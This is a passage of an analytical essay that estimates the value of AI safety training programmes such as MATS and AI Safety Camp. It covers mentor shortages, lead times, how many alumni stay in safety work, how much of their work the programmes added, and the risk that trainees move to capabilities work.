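But not all willing mentors are good ones. Twelve advisers rated the mentor applicants from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those who scored 7 or more, and took some who scored between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research. Some of the mentors it accepted then took fewer fellows than it offered them. MATS brought in others from a waiting list but still ended up with 77 fellows instead of 80. Mentors whom the advisers trusted were harder to find than mentors in general, though three unfilled places are not a severe shortage.

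The shortage is more serious after the fellowship. Teichman reports that technical organisations lack senior people to supervise junior staff, even when they have money to hire. Each senior researcher can manage only so many people before the quality of supervision falls, so organisations look for recruits who need little supervision. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors but faced internal limits on headcount.

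A researcher can have an hour or two a week to mentor a fellow for one summer but no time to supervise a new employee for years. This would explain how MATS could turn mentors away while employers complained of a shortage of mentors. It also means that funding more fellowships may produce people who can do supervised work but have nobody to supervise them. One reader of Teichman's report asked where junior researchers could gain more experience, and nobody in the published discussion answered.

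Funders of training programs can pay for longer extensions, which give fellows time to become independent, or for academic posts and research groups led by people who can supervise others. Either would cost more per person than another summer fellowship and bring in fewer people, but would do more to ease the shortage that employers describe.

### What employers say they need

MATS has asked employers about this twice. Its first study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), sorted researchers and support staff into three types. Iterators quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda. Connectors create new agendas. Amplifiers manage projects and people, and help others do more research. Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted iterators, as did safety organisations with fewer than ten staff. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers more, presumably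 because a growing group needs management.

In late 2025 employers still mostly wanted iterators, but most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed thought connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the day-to-day experimental work. If they are right, the kind of researcher that takes longest to train is becoming more valuable. Teichman's results are a summary of impressions from organisations that MATS selected, not a count, and nobody had checked how well the 2024 study's predictions had held up. MATS also has an interest in finding a need for training, although much of what employers told Teichman concerned the limits of fellowships like its own.

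Technical employers wanted people who could navigate a large shared codebase and work well across teams. At AI companies, building a safety technique into a commercial product is a separate job from research. For example, an engineer has to reduce harmful output without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Teichman says that nobody can study this outside the companies, and that it requires skills people usually develop over years in industry. Companies fill most of these jobs from their existing engineering staff, so a fellowship is a poor way to prepare for them.

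In policy, the main shortage was of people with both relevant knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed or how officials make policy. Reading doesn't teach much of what they need, such as how to build relationships with people who disagree or when to accept a partial victory. A policy fellow who spends three months writing a report alone may therefore learn less than one who spends them in a congressional office. These findings rest on fewer interviews than Teichman's findings about technical research.

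Amplifiers may be the easiest group to increase. Kidd called them the "low hanging fruit" of fieldbuilding on the podcast *Into AI Safety*. A good manager from another field still has to learn enough about AI safety to judge priorities, but already has the skill that takes longest to learn. Experienced managers and engineers may therefore become useful in months, while students with similar potential need years.

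### The price of a mentor's time

If premise 1 is right, another reason to train people early is that teaching takes senior researchers' time from research, and that time is worth most at the peak. Suppose a mentor spends three hours a week with a fellow for twelve weeks. If research done today is worth a tenth as much as research done at the peak, in line with Ord's rough estimate, a mentor who teaches today gives up research worth 3.6 hours of work at the peak, rather than the full 36 hours given up by teaching then. A fellow taught at the peak may also become independent only after the danger has passed.

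Early training saves less mentor time if direct work is already valuable, for instance because few people are doing it yet. It saves none if an hour of research is worth as much early on as it is later.

Fellows also make up for some of their mentor's time while they are learning. A full-time fellow works 480 hours over twelve weeks. If the mentor gives up 36 hours, the arrangement breaks even when an hour of the fellow's work is worth 7.5% of an hour of the mentor's. With one hour of supervision a week, the threshold is 2.5%. Mentoring could therefore be worthwhile even during the peak for the fellows' work alone, assuming that the work is useful and that the mentor would not have found a quicker way to get it done, perhaps with AI systems. However, 95% of mentors expected another fellow to slow their own projects, which suggests that fellows don't always make up for the time in a form their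 mentors value.

A stronger reason to begin early is that some trainees become mentors. Suppose each mentor trains one person a year, one trainee in ten becomes a mentor three years later, and no mentor ever leaves. The number of mentors eventually grows by about 8% a year. If trainees take eight years to become mentors, growth falls to about 6%. If one in five becomes a mentor after three years, growth rises to about 14%. Under these assumptions, the share of trainees who become mentors matters more than how quickly they do it, so a programme concerned with long-run growth should be willing to spend more on people who could become mentors.

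The number of MATS mentors grew by about 94% a year between 2022 and 2026, much faster than any of these rates. Most of that growth must have come from recruiting people who were already researchers, because few fellows could have become mentors so quickly. Growth can't continue at this rate indefinitely, because once most suitable researchers in the field are mentoring, further growth will depend on training new ones or attracting senior people from elsewhere.

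### Lead times and the three peak dates

Subtracting each lead time from each candidate peak date gives the latest year training could begin. These limits are generous, because someone who starts that late will reach the required level only when the peak arrives, having done no earlier work at that level.

| Level and kind of training | Lead time | Latest start for a 2027 peak | Latest start for a 2033 peak | Latest start for a 2050 peak |
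|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised work, through a fellowship | Up to 1 year | 2026 | 2032 | 2049 |
| Independent research, through a fellowship and extension, for people with research experience | 1–2 years | 2025–26 | 2031–32 | 2048–49 |
| Independent research, through an American doctorate | 5–6 years | 2021–22 | 2027–28 | 2044–45 |
| Agenda-setting | 3–8 years | 2019–24 | 2025–30 | 2042–47 |

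If the peak comes in 2027, almost all the useful training has already begun. Fellows who start at MATS in January 2027 will finish the main programme in April, with less than nine months of the year left. Anyone who decides to apply after early September 2026 is too late for that cohort. The summer 2026 fellows are better placed, because those who took extensions should finish them between about March and September 2027. A funder planning for a 2027 peak would get more from supporting these fellows, or from hiring experienced researchers and engineers directly, than from recruiting students.

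If the peak comes in 2033, there is time for every kind of training in the table, but not for much delay. A future agenda-setter who needs eight years should have started in 2025, while one who develops as fast as Nanda did could start as late as 2030. Fellowships could start as late as the early 2030s, unless they are meant to find the people who will later lead research groups and supervise the final cohorts.

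If the peak comes in 2050, a funder could postpone all of these programmes until the 2040s and still have trained researchers in time, so lead time alone would be no reason to spend now. The case for early training would depend on growth in the number of mentors. The 24 years from 2026 to 2050 are long enough for three to eight successive generations of mentors, provided that enough people in each generation stay in the field to teach the next.

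## How many trainees stay, and how many would have come anyway

Premise 3 is that trainees will still be doing safety work when the hazard peaks, and that they would not have been doing it without the programme. Programmes have collected a fair amount of evidence on the first claim and very little on the second.

### Staying, coming anyway and coming sooner

Retention is the share of trainees who are still doing safety work a given number of years after a programme. Additionality is the share of their later safety work that would not have happened without it. If trainees do an amount of safety work W after a programme and would have done W₀ without it, the programme's additionality is (W − W₀)/W. Researchers can observe W if they wait long enough, but they cannot observe W₀, so they have to estimate it from other people who resemble the trainees.

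A graduate who already has a job offer from a safety laboratory might take a three-month fellowship before the job starts, then stay in the job for ten years. She would count as a success in any survey of retention, but the fellowship's additionality would be zero, because she would have done the same ten years of work without it.

Now suppose that Mira has no offer, and that without the fellowship she would have spent another year applying before she got the same job. If she leaves the field in 2037 either way, she does ten years of safety work instead of nine, and additionality is 10%. The value of the extra year depends on when the peak comes. If it comes in 2027, the fellowship adds most of a year of work at the peak. If it comes in 2033, Mira would have been working in the field anyway, and the fellowship only makes her more experienced. So speeding people up is most valuable to a funder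 who expects an early peak, for whom long-term retention hardly matters.

Mira may also take a job that somebody else would have had. Even if she would otherwise have gone into finance, the field gains only the difference between her work and the runner-up's, unless the runner-up finds other safety work. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that a shortage of senior supervisors was keeping promising candidates out of the field, which suggests that such displacement is common. A programme's effect on its trainees may therefore overstate its effect on the field. Founders are an exception, because they create jobs for other people.

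### Where MATS alumni went

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. In total, 78% of respondents were doing safety work about six months to two years after they finished.

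The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not reply. Overall retention could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 was doing safety work, to 90%, if all of them were. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the 78% rate among respondents is probably too high for alumni as a whole. If non-respondents stayed at half the rate of respondents, overall retention would be 57%.

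The independent researchers are hard to classify because some may have had a grant and a plan, and others may have been between jobs. One respondent was a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had applied for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to continue. People in that position may leave because funders don't renew their grants or nobody hires them, so retention depends on later spending as well as the trainees' commitment. If only those who were employed or interning count as having stayed, the retention rate is 49% of respondents, or 23% of all alumni if every non-respondent had left.

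In its call for applications to the summer 2026 programme, MATS gives a slightly higher figure, saying that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. It also says that 10% of them have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. These alumni had finished the programme roughly one to four years earlier. MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up where each of its alumni worked, since this is usually public. If the 80% comes from those lookups, non-response should affect it much less than it would a survey. But the figure appears in an advertisement, and MATS decides which jobs count as AI safety or security.

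The 78% and 80% figures are about two years apart, and the two groups share many people. Perhaps most of those who leave do so soon after the programme, when they find that research doesn't suit them or can't get a job, and most of the rest stay. The figures can't establish this, because the groups only partly overlap and the field had more jobs in 2026 than in 2024.

The alumni survey that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025 is less useful on this question than its size suggests. It had 123 respondents, little more than a quarter of the 446 fellows MATS counted when it advertised the summer 2026 programme. An unsigned analysis of the MATS data breaks down 106 of the replies by cohort. It reports that 83% to 100% of each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation and 50% to 100% at a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most advanced AI models. Weighted by cohort size, the averages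 are 95% and 81%, so most respondents would have to work at both. The analysis gives a different range for safety organisations in its conclusions, 50% to over 80%. These figures can't all describe where people currently work. A companion overview, MATS (2026), advises treating the survey as an upper bound, which seems right.

### Other fellowships

A separate dataset covers 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and ERA. Its compiler used AI tools to extract career histories from people's profiles, then judged quickly and without a formal definition whether each person worked in AI safety. The share who did was close to MATS's 80%. When a reader expressed surprise, the compiler agreed that it would be odd if all nine fellowships kept people in the field as well as MATS does. The compiler called the results directional, and they are too informal to establish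 a retention rate.

The dataset is more reliable on how often people move between fellowships, because this takes less judgement to establish. 21.5% of fellows had done at least one other fellowship, with 12.4% doing one before the fellowship in question and 11.1% doing one after it. Only 6.9% of MATS fellows went on to another, compared with 20.2% of ERA fellows. The figures for later fellowships are probably a little low, because the dataset includes current fellows who have not had time to do another.

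A programme that counts a second fellowship as retention is counting further training as a result of training, though the fellowship may be just what someone needs to become independent.

### AI Safety Camp

*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) is the most direct attempt to estimate how many trainees became safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. The camp puts newcomers into small teams with a research mentor for a few weeks, and its organisers commissioned the report. Yagudin and another director of Arb Research, Holton and Yagudin's firm, had attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers commented on the report before publication.

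Only 24 of the camp's 249 past participants, about 10%, replied to a survey sent to all of them. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them further in a direction they were already taking. If nobody who did not reply had changed course because of the camp, the conversion rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%.

To avoid relying on these replies, Arb also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects and follow-up work. Holton and Yagudin then removed anyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp, including Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research. Holton and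 Yagudin estimated a conversion rate of 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

Many more participants ended up in the field than plausibly changed course. In the survey, 17 of the 24 respondents (71%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it, and about half of the 101 people whom Arb looked up had published on AI or AI safety. Most of them, like Mira, took part in a programme and then did what they were likely to do anyway. If each person's work counts equally, the eight who plausibly changed course account for about 17% of those who published. Counting all 21 raises the share to about 44%. In the survey, the four people who called the camp pivotal are 24% of the 17 working on safety.

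Each of these counts could be too high or too low. Removing people with research experience excludes machine learning researchers whom the camp persuaded to switch to safety, but keeps beginners who had decided to work on safety before applying. Counting publications misses people whose jobs don't involve publishing. The true figure could even be below 1.6%, because the four people who called the camp pivotal may be mistaken about what they would have done without it. Still, Holton had expected almost everyone to be on the way to safety research already, and was surprised to find several clear exceptions.

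### What people say about their own careers

In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of career influences, 60% of the 329 respondents named a programme that its capacity-building team funded among their top four. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that a quarter of respondents named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% named an effective altruism conference and 2% (six people) named MATS. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new, so it is weak evidence of how MATS compares with the others today.

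A funder can learn from these answers which programmes people remember as important. A respondent could put a university group in their top four and still believe they would have found AI safety without it. Because the survey sampled people who were already in or close to the field, a funder can't use it to calculate a retention rate.

Additionality is also harder to add up when people pass through several programmes. Gabriel Wu, who went from a Harvard discussion group to a workshop, a bootcamp and an internship, told Bergal that students in the group had pushed him to apply for things and made him much more likely to do the bootcamp. If every step was necessary, each programme can correctly claim credit for all of his later work, but adding up those claims would count the work several times. A foundation that funds most of the steps should therefore count his work once and compare it with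 the cost of all the steps.

Bergal's interviews also show why it matters which effect of a programme is counted. Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guessed that knowing people at Oxford who were thinking about AI safety led her to take it seriously about six months sooner. Marius Hobbhahn already had a grant for safety research when he joined MATS, so he would probably have been a safety researcher anyway. But he is sure that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, which gave him time to develop an agenda and introduced him to his first colleagues. MATS may therefore deserve much of the credit for an organisation that employs other researchers, even if it added almost nothing to the time Hobbhahn himself spends on safety.

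In its 2024 survey, MATS also asked alumni how the programme had affected their publications. By then 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum. MATS reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. In answer to a separate question, 14% said MATS had sped up publication by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six.

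The 78% is a poor guide to how much the programme added. It combines people who thought the programme probably made the difference with people who only thought it possible. A fellow who would otherwise have written a different paper with a different supervisor can also truthfully say that their paper would not exist without the programme. One alumnus described roughly that situation, saying that without MATS they would have spent the time learning to code and done similar research later, about the same amount in total. Another would probably not have gone into technical research at all, but was less than 70% confident that the change was for the better.

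The stipend in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month, but 30% of the alumni who responded said they would have taken part without pay. The stipend didn't affect whether these alumni took part, although the mentoring may still have changed what they did next.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the admission line

All these studies lack a comparison group. Even if a programme asked its alumni better questions or reached every one of them, it would not know what they would have done without it. Comparing them with rejected applicants could help answer that.

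A programme with a fixed number of places can estimate its effect by comparing applicants just above its admission cutoff with those just below, since the two groups are usually very similar. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Comparing all accepted applicants with all rejected ones would not work, because the accepted applicants were stronger to begin with. If the two groups near the cutoff later differ by more than chance would explain, the programme probably caused the difference. Suppose that three years later 70% of those just above the cutoff are doing safety work, compared with 50% of those just below. The programme has raised the share by 20 percentage points, and its additionality for people near the cutoff is 20/70, or about 29%.

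Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren applied this design to postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011). Reviewers score each application, and the scores largely determine which ones receive funding. Jacob and Lefgren compared people who applied between 1980 and 2000 and scored close to the cut-off. They found that a fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of around 20%. If fellows publish 1.2 papers for every one they would have published anyway, additionality is 0.2/1.2, or 17%.

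A funder of AI safety training wants to know whether people stay, as well as how much they publish. A later study of the same type of fellowship comes closer to measuring retention. In *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (2018), Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues examined people who applied between 1996 and 2008. According to NBER's *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (2018), they followed 14,276 applicants through the NIH's grant records up to 2015 and compared fellows with unsuccessful applicants whose applications looked very similar. This is weaker than comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line, because reviewers may have seen merits that the researchers' data did not capture.

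Fellows were 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points more likely to receive NIH research funding later, and 4.6 to 6.1 points more likely to win an R01, the grant that usually marks an independent research career. By this measure, every 16 to 22 fellowships produced one additional independent researcher. The gain in later funding is similar to AI Safety Camp's 5–10% conversion rate. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since one programme pays people with doctorates for years of research and the other takes newcomers for a few weeks. But it suggests that a single-digit effect would be normal even for a respected and expensive fellowship.

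Some programmes have no measurable effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President’s Grants for Young Scientists* compares medical researchers who won a Russian grant with those who applied and lost. The winners' articles and citations grew no faster after the competition than those of the rejected applicants. Combining this result with similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gives a small positive effect, but the author attributes it to maturation, because young scientists who already publish a lot tend to publish more later, with or without a grant. The effect of a selective safety fellowship is hard to measure for the same reason, since it chooses people who are improving quickly and would probably look impressive two years later without it.

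MATS appears to have the records for an admission-line study. For its summer 2026 programme, around 600 applicants reached the final stage, and 63 of those who received no offer went on a waiting list. The useful cut-off is in each mentor's ranking, between the last person to receive an offer and the first on the waiting list. The score needed to reach the final stage is also a clear cut-off, but it is the wrong one for this study because people who only just passed it almost never received an offer.

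Applicants just above and below the admission cutoff are probably very similar. According to MATS, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows, depending on the cohort. Results on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but not how well they did afterwards. Luck must therefore decide many close cases, which helps anyone trying to measure the programme's effect.

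The main difficulty is sample size. Suppose a study compared 60 people just above the cutoff with 60 just below it, and found 75% of the first group in safety work against 55% of the second. The 95% margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 17 points, so the study could detect an effect but couldn't show whether it was large or small. Pooling four cohorts of that size would cut the margin to about 8 points.

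Rejected applicants also try again. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* counts 569 returning and 1,638 first-time applicants for summer 2026. Some people just below the admission cutoff will get into a later cohort or a different fellowship, and their success will make the first programme look less effective. Dropping them from the study would bias the comparison more, because it would remove the most determined people from only the group below the cutoff. Researchers usually keep everyone in their original group and divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in participation. If 95% of the group above the cutoff and 35% of the group below it eventually take part, a 20-point difference in outcomes implies an effect of about 33 points for those whose participation depended on the original decision.

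Ryan Kidd of MATS has argued that the effect would be large. He says that many rejected applicants are skilled researchers or engineers who can't find anything better, and that the realistic alternative to a programme like his is to move to a research hub and hope a mentor answers an email. If he is right, applicants just below the admission cutoff should be much less likely to end up in safety work than those just above it. No AI safety programme appears to have published such a comparison. Kidd said an independent analysis would be better than an internal one.

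Such a study would be most useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for more places, since those would go to applicants just below the cutoff. It would be less useful for deciding whether to keep the programme at all, because the programme may affect stronger applicants differently. They have better alternatives, so it may add less to their careers. But they may also be more likely to found an organisation like Apollo, and a comparison of a few hundred people could easily miss such a rare and very valuable outcome.

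### Estimates for yearly exit and additionality

The later calculations depend on how many trainees leave each year and how many years of their work would not have happened without the training. The ranges below are judgements, and the evidence would also support somewhat different ones.

For selective fellowships such as MATS, a reasonable estimate is that 5–15% of alumni leave safety work each year, with 10% as a central guess. MATS's figure of 80% retention implies a loss of about 11% a year if its alumni had finished two years earlier on average, or 7% if they had finished three years earlier. The lower end allows for the possibility that most people who leave do so immediately after the programme. The upper end allows for generous definitions of safety work and for programmes that choose their trainees less carefully. Even the upper end would be too low for introductory courses, since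 many people take them without intending to change careers.

| Peak date | Years after training in 2026 | Still in safety work at 5% exit | At 10% exit | At 15% exit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2027 | 1 | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| 2033 | 7 | 70% | 48% | 32% |
| 2050 | 24 | 29% | 8% | 2% |

Retention makes little difference if the peak comes in 2027 but a large difference if it comes in 2050. The figures for 2050 are the least reliable, because the first MATS fellows finished in 2022 and nobody has seen how many of a cohort stay for ten years, let alone 24. If people who stay for the first few years tend to stay for good, assuming a constant exit rate will overstate the losses.

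Additionality is more uncertain. A range of 10–40% seems defensible, with a central guess of 20%. The counts from AI Safety Camp give 17%, 24% and 44%, and Jacob and Lefgren's result for NIH fellows gives 17%. The range should probably be lower for fellowships that take people who could already get safety jobs, and higher for programmes that introduce the subject to people who had never considered it, though fewer of those people will stay. The range covers only the effect on the trainees themselves and doesn't account for people they displace.

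Multiplying average retention by average additionality overestimates how many researchers a programme adds if the people it persuades to join are also the most likely to leave. Suppose that 80 of 100 trainees would have come anyway and leave at 5% a year, while the other 20 came because of the programme and leave at 15% a year. After seven years, 56 of the first group and 6 of the second are still doing safety work. Additionality among the 62 who remain is about 10%, down from 20% at the start.

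## How many trainees move to capabilities work, and how much that matters

The field loses a researcher whenever a trainee leaves safety work, but a trainee who leaves to make AI systems more powerful may also make the danger arrive sooner. Premise 4 is that the harm from these moves does not cancel out the good that other trainees do. Testing it requires a count of the trainees who make such moves and an estimate of how much harm each one does compared with the good a safety researcher does. The counts are rough, and the estimates of harm are opinions.

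### Jobs that are hard to classify

Some jobs are clearly capabilities work, such as research to make pretraining more efficient. Pretraining is the stage when a company trains a new model on a huge amount of text and other data, and doing it more efficiently helps make the next model more powerful.

A move to a safety team at the same company is harder to judge. Gabriel Wu directed Harvard's student AI safety group before joining OpenAI, where he works on alignment. His research may make OpenAI's models less dangerous, but it may also make them easier to sell, which would help fund more powerful ones.

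In a podcast interview from around the start of 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS gave two reasons for doing safety research at frontier companies. The first is that some research, such as studies of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, needs the most capable models. The second is that if one company sells a safer model that is nearly as good as the best, its rivals have no excuse for not making theirs safer too. Kidd thinks the first reason has limits, because much of the best research on the inner workings of models uses freely available ones. He also called the race between the companies very reckless.

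Safety research can make models more useful no matter where people do it. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Its inventors intended it as a safety technique, but it also turned models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions. Kidd told the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, that "all safety work is capabilities work", since people want a faster plane once they know they can steer it. He was evenly split on whether RLHF had advanced capabilities unnecessarily. Somebody else would probably have developed it soon, and the more capable models that followed made new kinds of safety research possible.

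### The published counts

In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) said they were working on AI capabilities. MATS had originally reported five people, or 7%, but then removed two who had finished the programme too late for the survey and two who had replied too late. Restoring the two late replies would give three people out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considers that figure misleading because it omits other alumni who also replied late.

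The capabilities category is blurred. Of those three people, only one was clearly doing capabilities work. According to MATS, that person was on Anthropic's pretraining team, another had a job at Anthropic that combined alignment with pretraining, and the third was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator for defensive technology. Respondents on safety teams at the large AI companies generally said that they worked on alignment or control, and some of them also ticked the capabilities box.

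One person out of 72 is also too few to give a reliable percentage. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true share could have been as high as 7%. They were not, and someone who now works on capabilities has a reason to ignore a survey from a safety programme.

Chris Clay, who compiled a dataset of 647 fellows from nine fellowships, estimated that 4.5% of them, around 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. He used career profiles, so his estimate doesn't depend on who answers a survey. But some of the 30 may work in policy or security rather than capabilities, and the estimate excludes people who do capabilities work at smaller companies.

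The highest figure comes from MATS. In the discussion of Bergal's essay on capacity-building, Kidd wrote that data on alumni careers over time show eight people in safety roles for each one in capabilities. If 80% of alumni work in safety, as MATS says elsewhere, then about 10% work on capabilities, seven times the share in the 2024 survey. Alumni have had more time to change jobs since then, and the career data may include people who did not answer the survey. Kidd did not explain how he classified jobs like the ones at Anthropic.

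Newer and more independent figures are scarce. The 2025 alumni survey shows how many respondents worked at frontier companies, but MATS does not separate safety staff from other staff, so the survey cannot show how many moved to capabilities work. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programmes, audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). Only two published a response rate for the survey behind their claims about alumni, and none published a comparison group. In September 2026 MATS advertised for someone to build a reliable record of what its fellows go on to do. In the advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS concedes that its understanding of its impact is "still more qualitative than it should be".

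### The break-even rule

Let r be the number of trainees who enter capabilities work for each one who enters safety work. Let h be the harm a capabilities researcher does, as a multiple of the good a safety researcher does. The net gain per safety entrant is then:

1 − rh

The gain falls to zero when h equals 1/r. For example, if eight trainees enter safety for each one who enters capabilities, training does net harm only when a capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. The table applies this rule to each of the three counts. It treats independent researchers as safety entrants and assumes Clay's finding that about 80% of the fellows in his dataset work in safety.

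| Count | Safety entrants per capabilities entrant | Gain if h = 1/10 | Gain if h = 1 | Gain if h = 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 56 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Clay's dataset | 18 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| MATS career data | 8 | 0.99 | 0.875 | 0 |

The differences between the counts matter little when h is 1 or less, but a great deal when it is 8.

Kidd thinks h is small. In 2023, MATS estimated that one more median fellow working on safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers, which puts h between 1/10 and 1/5. It argued that most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. Kidd now puts h at about 1/100, though he thinks 1/10 isn't crazy.

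These estimates are for the median capabilities researcher, and trainees who leave safety may not take median jobs. Two of the three MATS alumni worked at least partly on pretraining at one of the leading companies. If a researcher in such a job advances dangerous capabilities twenty times as much as the median researcher, an h of 1/10 becomes 2, and the gain at a ratio of 8 to 1 falls from 0.99 to 0.75. Because h is measured relative to the value of safety research, it also rises if that research achieves little. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said in the same discussion that most current alignment work is useless, as he thinks most work in any field is.

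Competition for jobs lowers h, because trainees displace other candidates in capabilities work as well as in safety. If Anthropic would otherwise have filled a pretraining job with someone just as able, the trainee who took it made little difference. Frontier companies have plenty of money and applicants, so this probably happens often.

The rule also leaves out safety researchers' own contributions to capabilities. Let d be what each safety researcher contributes to capabilities, as a fraction of what a full-time capabilities researcher contributes. The gain is then 1 − (r + d)h. If d is a quarter, eight safety researchers together contribute as much to capabilities as two full-time capabilities researchers, or twice as much as the one trainee in nine who switched to capabilities work. With h equal to 1, the gain falls from 0.875 to 0.625.

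Nobody has measured d, and it must vary widely between kinds of research. A test that detects deception probably has a lower d than a method for making models follow instructions more reliably. One participant in the discussion worried most about methods that make today's models dependable enough to sell but stop working on much more capable ones. If companies release more powerful models because of such methods, some people classified as safety researchers in every survey may be doing net harm.

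### Counting only the people a programme moved

The published counts include everyone who goes into capabilities work after a programme, but r should include only those who went because of the programme. MATS said in 2023 that most of its fellows, who were typically postgraduates in technical subjects, would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. A fellow who would have joined a pretraining team without MATS does no additional harm by attending, unless the programme makes them better at the job or helps them get a more influential one.

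If a programme excludes capabilities entrants who would have gone there anyway, it must also exclude safety entrants who would have done safety work anyway, and this second correction makes r larger. Suppose that of 100 alumni, 80 are in safety work and 10 are in capabilities work. If additionality is 20%, the central guess for fellowships, the programme is responsible for only 16 of the 80. If it is also responsible for one of the 10, r is 1/16. If it is responsible for five of them, r is 5/16, and the programme breaks even when h is 3.2, instead of the 8 implied by the uncorrected counts.

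The value of r can also be negative. Suppose 10 of the 100 went into capabilities work, but 14 would have done so without the programme. The programme has then moved 16 people into safety and kept four out of capabilities, so r is −1/4 and the gain per safety entrant is more than 1. MATS tried to encourage this outcome in 2023 by advertising mainly to people who already worried about AI risk, asking applicants difficult questions about it, and paying much less than the median fellow could have earned in an industry internship.

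An admission-line study, which Thomas-Walters also proposes, would show whether r is positive or negative if the researchers counted capabilities jobs in both groups. But since those jobs are rare, it would need an even larger sample than a study of retention alone.

For now, a reasonable central guess is that movement into capabilities work cancels about an eighth of the gain from a selective fellowship (r = 1/8, h = 1). More pessimistic values of r = 0.3 and h = 2 would raise the deduction to 60%, while Kidd's optimistic value of h would reduce it to almost nothing. These figures don't account for d.

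### Does the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers determine risk?

Another participant in the discussion of Bergal's essay offered a defence of training that seems to work even if half of all trainees go into capabilities work. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme added 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. The participant made up these figures and thought an even split was very pessimistic for MATS.

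This defence assumes that risk depends only on the ratio. Adding one person to a field of 10,000 would then matter a tenth as much as adding one to a field of 1,000, so h would be about 1/10. The argument is therefore the 1 − rh rule again, with h taken from the sizes of the two fields, and it gives no separate reason to believe that h is small. It also implies that a programme that sent 4,500 people into capabilities work and 500 into safety would slightly reduce risk, because the ratio would fall to 9.7 to 1, even though the capabilities workforce would grow by 45%.

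The ratio is the right measure under one simple model. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after 80,000 researcher-years of capabilities work, and safety depends only on how many researcher-years of safety work people have done by then. Without the programme, AI becomes dangerous in eight years, after 8,000 researcher-years of safety work. With 500 more people in each field, it becomes dangerous in about 7.6 years, after about 11,400 researcher-years of safety work. That is four to five months sooner, but with over 40% more safety research.

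In reality, setting up new regulators and making long sequences of discoveries take calendar time. Hiring more safety researchers does little to speed up either, so the ratio leaves out the harm from the lost months. The model also treats researchers as the only source of progress. Companies can improve their systems by spending more on computing power too, so each additional capabilities researcher matters less than in the model.

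Faster progress in capabilities would also bring the hazard peak forward and leave less time for training. If the peak moved from 2033 to 2032, a student who began a six-year doctorate in 2027 would finish a year after it. That student would still count as a safety entrant in any survey, but would contribute nothing as an independent researcher before the peak.

A single cohort is unlikely to have such a large effect. If the programme had moved all ten capabilities entrants in the earlier example into that work, they would add 0.1% to a capabilities workforce of 10,000 and bring forward a peak seven years away by less than three days. A field of 1,000 safety researchers would lose about seven researcher-years of work before the peak. The 16 people moved into safety would add 112 researcher-years if they all stayed for the seven years.

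But if each of the ten does as much for capabilities as twenty ordinary researchers, the peak comes about seven weeks sooner, the safety field loses about 140 researcher-years and the programme does net harm. If the programme is responsible for only one of the ten, the loss falls to 14 researcher-years and the programme still looks good. Where the few capabilities entrants work, and whether they would have gone there anyway, therefore matters more to a funder than whether the overall ratio is 8 to 1 or 18 to 1.

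### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

One participant in the discussion raised a more serious objection: loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of efforts to get people working on existential risk. The participant wasn't sure these companies should count as results of capacity-building, but thought that if they do, capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good so far.

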